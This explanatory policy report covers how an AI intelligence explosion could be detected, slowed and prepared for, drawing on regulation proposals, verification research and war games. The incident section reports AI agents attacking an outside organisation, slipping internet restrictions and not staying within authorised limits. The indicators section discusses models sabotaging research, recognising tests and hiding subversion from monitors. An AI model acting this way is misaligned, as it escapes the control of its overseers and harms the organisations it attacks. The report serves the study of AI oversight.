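| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the incident |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run of this kind |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents as the likely source, and the victim had made the attack public by then. METR's investigation found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, so the monitors missed far more than a single system. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, nine days would bring as much progress as three months do now.

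The pause covered reinforcement learning that prepared OpenAI's latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It announced these measures 29 days after it identified the agents, and it decided for itself how long the measures should last.

Incident-reporting laws might not have covered the attack. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve death or injury. One category covers models that deceive their developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code gives signatories up to five days to report a serious cyberattack after learning their model was involved, but the uncertainty about unreleased models could matter here too. Authorities can also use more general powers. Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the breach in September,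 and Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the AI industry more widely.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

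OpenAI acted faster and more broadly in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

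A few days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions show that a leading developer can stop valuable work at short notice, even during a race. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but the company itself would decide when that condition was met.

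## How could an intelligence explosion be detected and slowed?

OpenAI was able to pause its training in September because it knew what its own agents had done. A government that wanted to order such a pause would first have to find out that AI research was accelerating. It would then have to slow the research in a way that no important developer could evade.

### Signs that AI is taking over the research

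*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some measure how much of the research AI does. Others measure how fast AI is improving, or whether people still understand the research well enough to control it.

Automating AI research could make oversight harder or easier. AI systems can produce more code and experiments than people have time to review. But they also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would tolerate.

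| Indicator | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Whether AI could do more of the research | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects, and answers can leak into training data |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | The outcome depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
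| Trials in which an AI system has orders to sabotage research | How much sabotage the company's monitoring would catch | A system that follows orders may behave differently from one that acts on its own |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight the AI needs | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast software is improving | Larger training runs can produce the same change |
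| Staff surveys about productivity | Which teams AI helps most, including safety teams | People judge their own speed badly |
| Surveys about AI's part in major decisions | Whether people still direct the research | Staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Software records of how researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to supervising AI | Priorities can change for other reasons, and time spent is not the same as attention |
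| Defects in AI's work | Whether errors get past reviewers | Reviewers count only the defects they find, often long afterwards |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | The best-hidden attempts go uncounted |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people | Hiring also depends on funding and the job market |
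| How a company divides its compute | A shift towards running AI researchers | One data centre can serve customers and researchers at the same time |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Chip prices and salaries also change the share |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much freedom AI has | AI may rarely use a permission, or may act without one |

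Job losses among researchers could be a very late sign of an intelligence explosion. If AI did 90% of the work on every project, each person could complete ten times as many projects, so a company might hire more people until AI could do the remaining 10% as well.

Most indicators have several possible explanations, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading them together. For example, it would be worrying if AI took part in more major decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. A fall in the compute needed to reach a given score is easier to interpret when the company reports how much its training compute has grown. METR used such figures to rule out faster compute growth as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

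Even good indicators would take time to show a trend. In the earlier illustration with r = 1.5, the first three doublings of software efficiency take nearly ten months, and the next seven take less than eight. A government that waited for three successively shorter doublings, to be sure the trend was not chance, would have used more than half the time it had before software became a thousand times as efficient.

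It would also have to decide which readings justified action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that companies that publish such figures have not proposed values at which they would impose limits. The closest is OpenAI's promise to halt development if new generations arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. The paper also criticises the sabotage trials for testing automated monitoring rather than human understanding. A company could do well in these trials even if none of its employees understood what its automated researchers were doing.

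### Reporting, audits and embedded evaluators

Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report the most important indicators in a standard form. The reports would cover what might hold back an intelligence explosion, whether one had begun, and how well people were overseeing the research. For example, estimating r better requires knowing how much each company spends on research staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to assume a ratio for research compute because companies do not publish one.

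Companies would object to publishing much of this, since it could reveal their strategies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, which might release only totals for the whole industry. Those totals could hide a single company pulling ahead, so officials would need to see each company's figures.

Anthropic proposed its own mandatory reporting rules in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Outside experts would test their models in four areas, including automated research that could accelerate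 the other dangers. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Six months is a long time between reports if AI progress is accelerating. A company that has doubled its pace makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in a year.

Zvi Mowshowitz worries that a company could satisfy any reporting rule without revealing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he cannot see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law, separate from the scaling policy it uses for its own decisions. He supports independent audits of the reports, but asks who would do them, and who would decide what a report must contain and whether it is good enough.

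An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Such an evaluator would be harder to mislead than an ordinary auditor, who mostly sees what the company prepares, because they could compare a report with the logs behind it and observe how a model was trained. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention similar arrangements at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

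Anthropic promised in September to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but says that neither company has delivered full employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect. The terms of publication matter as much as access, as Anthropic's deletions from METR's report showed. If evaluators reported directly to a regulator, a company could share its secrets with the government without revealing them to competitors.

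### Amodei's two essays

The promise about evaluators came from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was beginning to help build its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what agents might do outside their assigned task (summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable misaligned agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

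Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, common safety standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that the second step would need government support because some kinds of cooperation between companies are legally difficult. For the third, he wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

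On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed with principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the most detailed summary. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model, began using one internally, or released one. This would close much of the gap that leaves unreleased models without scrutiny. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

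The other two principles concern speed. Amodei wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help develop its successors. He also wants an agency to set capability thresholds and stop companies from training or deploying models that cross them unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. The rule would work only if the agency could measure safety, which is harder than measuring capability.

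Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think this difficulty makes the whole plan unworkable. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so judging models one by one could give a stamp of approval to companies that continue dangerous work. A waiting period partly avoids their objection, because it gains time even if no one knows how dangerous the model is.

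### How a waiting period would work

Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, the developer could use the new model for safety work but not to advance the next frontier models. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, while still letting people use AI as a research assistant.

Anthropic is already trying a shorter version. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company waits 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable successors. During the wait, staff may use the model for security and safety research once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

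Suppose that each generation of AI does most of the work of building the next one, and that a legal hold adds 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, to each cycle. For a developer that needs 90 days to build a generation, the hold would lengthen the cycle to 165 days and reduce output from about four generations a year to 2.2. If AI later cut the building time to 14 days, the cycle would take 89 days with the hold, and the developer would produce about four generations a year instead of 26.

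| Time needed to build a generation | Generations a year with no hold | With a 14-day hold | With a 75-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 14 days | 26.1 | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 4.8 |

The 75-day hold removes a larger share of generations as the loop speeds up, from 45% when each takes 90 days to build to 84% when each takes 14. It would allow at most 4.9 generations a year, however fast the AI worked. It would also rule out the singular growth described earlier, which Ord proved impossible unless the time between generations approaches zero.

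A hold does not limit how much each generation improves. After four generations, software would be 16 times as efficient if each generation doubled its efficiency, and 625 times as efficient if each increased it fivefold. Chan, Winter and colleagues list a more direct option, a limit on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. This would cover large jumps, but regulators would need a trustworthy measure of capability.

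### How developers could get around it

The developer could continue research during the hold using its older models. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it three times as fast. In 75 days with the old model, researchers would achieve as much as in 50 days with the new one, so the hold would delay them by only 25 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, they would achieve as much in 15 days with it as in 75 days with the old one, and the delay would be 60 days. The rule would therefore cause little delay at first, but much more if new models began to speed up research far more than their predecessors.

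Amodei's rule covers only a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, so a developer could also improve its AI in many small steps and claim that none was large enough to trigger the rule. It might use unfinished versions of a model before training officially ended. The exemption for safety work is another problem, because a better method of making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful for research. An embedded evaluator could catch some of this, but would often have to judge what the research was for.

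Other developers would weaken the hold further. If the rule applied only to the company that built the model, a competitor could rent the model after its release and use it to improve its own models. If the rule applied to everyone, the agency would have to find out which customers were doing frontier research. A foreign developer could ignore the law, but it would still need a comparable model.

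The time gained may also be too short for the necessary checks. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's acceleration, slightly longer than a 75-day hold, and its team still disagreed about some of the evidence. An agency that could extend the hold would be better off, but the company would pressure it each time it did.

Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, said nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from dramatically accelerating. He is partly right, because a company could still speed up progress by improving each generation more or making better use of its old models. But if the hold worked as intended, it would prevent the fastest version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems replace themselves every few days or weeks.

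Delaying a single model gives safety staff more time, but it doesn't limit how fast later generations follow. Anthropic moved the main training of its next model from November to January 2027, and Mynavi News reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security are still inadequate then. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work and is moving more than 100 others. Diario TI reports that it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

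### Stronger proposals in Congress

Two proposals in Congress would prohibit some AI research until the government has safeguards. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for the Human Control Over AI Act in late September. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*). The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

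In the same month, independent Senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause all advanced AI development.

| | Amodei's waiting period | Khanna's planned bill | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A much more capable frontier model | Recursive self-improvement, or AI that changes its own goals or controls | Superintelligence for the ban, and advanced AI development for the pause |
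| Duration | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | Permanent for the ban, and until a new agency has rules and reviews in place for the pause |
| Enforcement | Evaluators inside companies, and regulators with power to block models | Licences, auditors inside companies who report to the agency, and criminal penalties | Up to 20 years in prison, a "corporate death penalty", and supervised destruction of banned systems |

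Both bills have a problem with their trigger. The scope of Khanna's depends on how the final text defines self-improvement. If the term covers only systems that improve themselves without people, companies could continue almost everything they do now, and the ban might apply only once an explosion was well under way. If it covers any use of AI to develop better AI, the ban would stop much of today's research until the agency approved it.

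Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include even systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would argue that existing models already qualify, in which case the law would require their destruction. Courts or the new agency would have to decide how broad the range must be. The pause does not depend on this definition. It would also be the hardest of these measures to evade domestically, because a developer could not continue by switching to an older model.

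Khanna would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable shutdown controls, logging or containment, and on anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. The threat of prosecution might make staff less willing to obey a reckless order. Developers would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, which would give insurers a reason to examine its safety.

Neither bill seems likely to become law soon. In December, Congress had still not agreed on what a federal AI law should contain. Common Dreams described the November elections as a landslide for the Democrats, which may help the bills' sponsors in the Congress that meets in January 2027. But unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. President Trump, who has opposed measures that might hinder the industry, has two more years in office, and overriding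 a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Narrower rules on reporting or evaluators have better prospects because some developers say they want them. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy institute LawAI, doubts that Anthropic really wants them. He wrote on social media that the company had supported only one federal bill, which did none of the things Amodei's essay recommends. According to Common Dreams, the bill, an October draft, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law.

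In his November essay, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws and promises to make his five principles one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock has suggested writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it in public.

Governments could prepare ways to slow AI research without deciding in advance when to use them. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that officials work out with companies and data-centre operators how to pause particular research tasks in an emergency. This would be less disruptive than cutting power to a whole data centre, which might also serve hospitals and banks. They also recommend isolated networks for some tests and uses of automated researchers, so that a system that escaped its controls could not reach the internet.

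### Verifying an international limit

An American hold or ban would not bind China, and each country would hesitate to slow down if it could not tell whether the other had. Sanders and Casar want American policy to pursue a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. Khanna also wants enforceable agreements. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that tools to check compliance be developed before countries negotiate such agreements. The work they cite on the subject includes *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project.

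*Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how to check compliance with rules for AI development and deployment without exposing secrets. It considers work that uses thousands of advanced chips, and identifies six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

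Each layer could catch violations that the others missed. For example, if each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and their failures were independent, a violation would escape all six about 1.6% of the time. The chance of escape would be higher if a government could defeat several layers in the same way, for instance by hiding an entire data centre from inspectors.

Countries could begin with the layers of verification that rely on people, because these need no new hardware. An engineer who knows that a company has broken a 75-day hold can report it even if the chips keep no useful record. But engineers may be afraid to speak, especially in an authoritarian state, and fewer people would know what the AI was doing during an intelligence explosion.

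Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies needed for the technical layers do not yet exist or have not been through demanding tests. Security features inside chips take time to spread, because manufacturers have to design them into new chips while older ones remain in use. Monitoring devices could cover existing chips sooner, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the devices and was not using them to steal its models.

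A limit on self-improvement would be harder to verify than a limit on the number of chips. An inspector would need to know which model was running and whether it was answering customers' questions or designing its successor. The two activities can use the same hardware, and a developer might describe forbidden research as safety work.

Verification would also become harder during a software-driven explosion. If software became 100 times as efficient, a project that once required 10,000 chips might need only 100, far fewer than the number in the large installations that Baker and colleagues consider. Inspectors would then have to find and monitor much smaller data centres.

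## What would help society adapt to an intelligence explosion?

Limits on self-improving AI may come too late or prove impossible to verify, but society could still reduce the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, defined as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability once a given number of people have it. The paper argues that controlling who develops and uses AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that these controls block good uses along with bad ones.

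The table compares the main preparations. The times are rough judgements, because they depend heavily on money and political agreement.

| Preparation | Harm it reduces | Time to build | Value if no explosion comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | Confusion and delay in a crisis | Months, or years if they need new laws | Useful in ordinary cyberattacks and accidents |
| Safe use of AI in government | Slow or badly informed decisions | Months for access, years for training and hiring | Better public services |
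| Medical countermeasures and outbreak monitoring | Engineered pandemics | Years | Protection against natural pandemics, though stockpiles expire |
| Protection of critical computer systems | Attacks by criminals, states or uncontrolled AI | Weeks for some repairs, years to replace old equipment | Protection against present-day attacks |
| Law-following AI and published rules | Abuse or seizure of power | Months to publish rules, years to develop reliable tests | Useful wherever governments already use AI |
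| Capable AI for courts, legislatures and civil society | Abuse that nobody outside the government can detect | Months to buy, years to build expertise | Better scrutiny of government |

### Emergency plans

Chan and colleagues want governments to maintain response plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including kinds that cause mass unemployment, international instability or loss of control. To save time in a crisis, a plan has to specify the event that triggers it, the official who decides whether that event has happened, the powers that official gains, and the date those powers end.

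For example, an emergency plan might apply when AI agents are running without permission on the computers of at least three companies. The head of the national cybersecurity agency could then order data centres to disconnect the affected machines for up to 72 hours, and only a court could extend the order. Officials would not lose the first day finding out who was in charge, though they might still argue about the facts. The time limit is needed because a government could otherwise use a vague emergency to disconnect its opponents.

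Choosing a trigger for an intelligence explosion as a whole is harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing beforehand on a clear starting point, such as when AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers. That threshold would need a precise definition, because AI already writes well over 50% of Anthropic's code but leads well under 50% of its research.

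### Faster government

Governments could also use AI to respond faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments revise the rules that keep officials in sensitive jobs from using the best models, sign confidentiality agreements with developers, and train staff before they have to rely on AI advice. They also recommend that governments pay specialists in areas such as AI policy and information security more, and stop using hiring procedures that reject skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications.

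AI would speed up only part of the process of making regulations. Suppose a new regulation takes three months to draft, three months for officials to analyse public comments, and six months of compulsory notice periods, legal review and votes. If AI made the first two steps ten times as fast, the process would still take 6.6 months instead of 12. To go much faster, a legislature would have to authorise temporary measures in advance and allow public consultation while they were in force.

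Faster AI advice also leaves officials less time to notice mistakes. A government could start with tasks where people can easily catch them, such as finding conflicts between a draft bill and existing law. It could have another developer's model check important advice. But two models may make the same mistake, so someone who understands the subject has to be able to overrule both.

### What policy exercises have found

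Officials can look for gaps in their plans by acting out a crisis, and Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. In Infinite Potential, a series run by the research organisation RAND, participants respond to fictional AI emergencies. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus that causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

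The participants' recommendations depended on questions they could not settle during the crisis. They disagreed about whether AI made existing biological threats worse or created a fundamentally new one, and whether the government should restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. They also had to decide what would justify escalation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority was better monitoring and early warning of outbreaks.

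An earlier scenario in the series was about loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which between 11 and 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

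The players first failed to establish who had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan, but if it was an uncontrolled AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks, and they could hardly do both. They also wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines, but did not know which ones these were or whether the government could shut them down. They wished they had backup systems, secure communications and a private channel to China. The United States has since announced such a channel for AI incidents.

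European officials had similar trouble with a simpler crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. Because nobody had agreed beforehand on what counted as a national crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they were in one. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressure on the first company was no longer enough, and international negotiations were too slow to help.

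Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies, covers years of competition instead of a single emergency. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, government policy was usually slow and reactive. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it in their own decisions. Players generally cooperated only when a government made them, and they often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, but when one bloc was clearly losing, it often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

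### How little a game can prove

An exercise cannot show that a crisis is likely, because the organisers decide in advance that one will happen. The uncontrolled agents in RAND's game appear in the second round whatever the players do in the first. Intelligence Rising similarly assumes a race towards advanced AI, so its players can be expected to race.

The players may also behave differently from the people who would make the real decisions. Of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises, 33 were analysts, and one group had only one current or former official. Players in a two-hour game also don't face the political or military consequences of a bad choice. The results of Intelligence Rising come from the three lead facilitators' reflections on games they had run, although an independent expert led the interviews.

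Exercises are more useful for finding gaps. If no player knows who may order a data centre to disconnect, the organisers can check afterwards whether anyone has that authority. Smith and colleagues plan further exercises in which players may get prepared plans or the ability to identify an attacker quickly. If they gave these aids to some groups at random, they could learn whether the aids improve decisions.

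It also helps if the players are people who would have responsibilities in a real crisis. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an exercise in which members of two congressional committees played the American side in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side.

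### Defences that take years

Some of the gaps these exercises reveal, such as a lack of factories or trial networks, would take much longer to fill than a missing telephone number. In the earlier example of a vaccine that takes two months to design and ten to deliver, designing it ten times as fast would save only 1.8 months, while factories and trial networks that halved the delivery time would save five.

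Early warning could be just as valuable. If infections doubled every four days, a monitoring system that detected the outbreak 20 days sooner would let the response begin when 1/32 as many people were infected. Monitoring would also help against natural pandemics, and it is less likely than vaccine research to teach anyone how to make a weapon.

Private companies have little reason to maintain factories for a disease that may never appear. Governments could pay for the factories directly, or use advance market commitments, in which they promise, before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a certain standard. Chan and colleagues list these commitments as one way to support useful work that the market neglects.

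Protecting critical computer systems should begin with an inventory. In the European exercises, national agencies had no overall assessment of how exposed power, water and government systems were, so they could not decide what to protect first. Operators can repair some flaws within weeks, but replacing old equipment may take years. They also need backups that an attacker cannot reach through the network, and manual controls that work when the software fails.

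The players in the Robot Insurgency exercises called such measures "no-regret" options, because they help whether the attacker is a state, a terrorist group or an AI system. They were less sure about shutdown switches in robots and vehicles. A switch could stop a compromised machine, but it might also give attackers a new target and raise questions about civil rights.

Governments can prepare without predicting exactly what AI will be able to do. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that policymakers set up a framework for decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks even though the capabilities and timing are unknown.

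### Safeguards on power

Better defences against criminals would do little to stop a government that turned AI against its own citizens. Soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part, so any AI that replaced them would have to be able to refuse too. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring that AI systems used by governments follow the law.

It is hard to specify when an AI should refuse an order that may be illegal. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a system told to obey both the US Constitution and the president. The president then gives it an order that may be unconstitutional. If the system refused whenever it saw a 1% chance that an order was illegal, it would obstruct much legitimate government. If it refused only when it was 99% certain, a clever lawyer could raise enough doubt about the illegality of almost any order to make it obey. It could refer uncertain cases to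 a court, but the court would need a procedure fast enough for an emergency.

A leader who controlled the legislature could also change the law first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might therefore refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. But whoever wrote that rule, probably a private company, would be deciding what an elected government may do. Legislatures could reduce this problem by debating the rule and writing it into law before any leader wanted to break it.

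Publishing the rules an AI system is supposed to follow would let outsiders check its behaviour against them. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such rules for their models, and Chan and colleagues propose that governments share similar information about the systems they use. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that countries could negotiate more easily if they knew how each other's AI would behave. But a system may not obey its published rules, so independent testers would have to look for hidden loyalties as well as ordinary mistakes.

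Courts, legislatures and civil society also need AI that is good enough to check the government's AI. Suppose an agency uses AI to make 100,000 decisions a month about who receives benefits, and a legislative committee has ten staff who can each review 20 decisions a day. The staff could review about 4,000 a month, or 4%. With capable AI, they could screen every decision and read the most suspicious ones themselves.

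Wider access increases the risk of misuse, but a court can use an advanced model under supervision even if the model isn't released to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse want as many people as possible to have AI advice, but want developers to block especially dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons.

### Choosing what comes first

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people eventually invent all of them. Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to speed up technologies that reduce serious dangers and slow down those that increase them. For example, it would be safer to have rapid vaccine production before AI that can design viruses.

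MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the order in which technologies arrive depends partly on which projects get money and talent. Collecting good data on a problem now could bring AI that helps with it a few months sooner, which could be valuable during an intelligence explosion. Governments could also offer prizes, tax incentives or computing power for the work they want done first.

This principle is hard to apply when the same technology is useful for both defense and attack. A model that understands viruses well enough to design vaccines may also help someone design a virus, and a tool that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. The best candidates are therefore technologies that attackers have little use for, such as outbreak monitoring, reliable backups and faster ways to install security patches.

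### Adaptation buffers

A dangerous capability usually does not reach everyone at once. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Society needs this time to build resilience against misuse, according to *Helen Toner*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast.

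In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep powerful AI away from everyone who might misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress the burdens of nonproliferation. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing inspections and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Software has no comparable ingredient, although training the most advanced models still takes large numbers of chips.

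The four-month gap between the best closed models and the best open ones gives a rough idea of how long a buffer might last. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into software used by 5,000 hospitals, and that an open model will have the same ability 17 weeks later. The developer keeps the model private but lets the software's makers use it to find the flaws. Confirming the flaws and producing safe repairs takes seven weeks, which leaves ten weeks to install them.

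| Hospitals repaired each week | Protected in time if the developer gives warning at once | Protected in time if it waits five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

To reach the higher rate, the government would need to train repair teams and list the hospitals that use the software before the buffer began. The developer would also need to arrange in advance a way to give the software's makers access to the model without exposing it to thieves. Even then, publishing a repair could help attackers, who can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. Hospitals at the end of the queue might have to disconnect vulnerable equipment while they waited.

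An intelligence explosion could make the buffer much shorter. If every developer moved ten times as fast and followers stayed four months of today's progress behind the leader, the buffer would last only about 12 days, too short to produce the repairs. If only the leader accelerated, the buffer might grow, but everyone else would depend on the leader to use its capability responsibly. Even today's four months would probably be too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine against a biological weapon, so most of the defence would have to exist already.

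### What to do first

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not put all their recommendations in order of urgency, but their arguments about closing opportunities suggest this sequence:

| Order | Measure | Why it cannot wait, or can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreements to share power, and limits on how much power a small group can gain | People who expect to win will stop supporting them |
| 2 | Collective action by AI researchers against reckless employers | Researchers lose their influence once AI can replace them |
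| 3 | Choosing responsible and competent leaders | Leaders often stay in office for years |
| 4 | Rules for resources in space | Countries may make major agreements by about 2027 |
| 5 | Access to AI and training for public servants | Officials need experience before a crisis |
| 6 | Rules for how AI should act in high-stakes conflicts | Early rules may shape later systems |
| 7 | AI tools for forecasting, checking arguments and making agreements | People need time to test them and learn when to trust them |
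| 8 | Research on whether some AI systems should have rights | Industries may come to depend on the first answer |
| 9 | Expertise in technologies likely to arrive late, such as nanotechnology | A few specialists are enough for now |

For the second measure, they propose a "union of concerned computer scientists" whose members would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed certain limits. Investors, customers, journalists and voters can also put pressure on AI companies and will keep some of that influence for longer.

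Some rules could be agreed in advance but take effect only when they are needed. Countries might agree to restrictions on claims to resources in space that would apply only after an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. Such a rule would impose little burden if neither event occurred, which supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that much of the preparation is a precaution with little downside. The argument is weaker for spreading chip production across several countries, which would be expensive whether or not an explosion came.

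MacAskill and Moorhouse think research is the most important work on AI rights now. They suggest that conscious AI systems might need a right to permanently leave bad conditions, and that developers should perhaps need a living person's consent to simulate them.

The most surprising suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion earlier to make it less abrupt. If developers discovered more software improvements now, fewer would remain for automated researchers to find quickly, and shortages of compute might slow the process sooner. This could lower the peak speed, but nobody knows how many improvements there are to find. Starting earlier would also leave less time for all the other measures.

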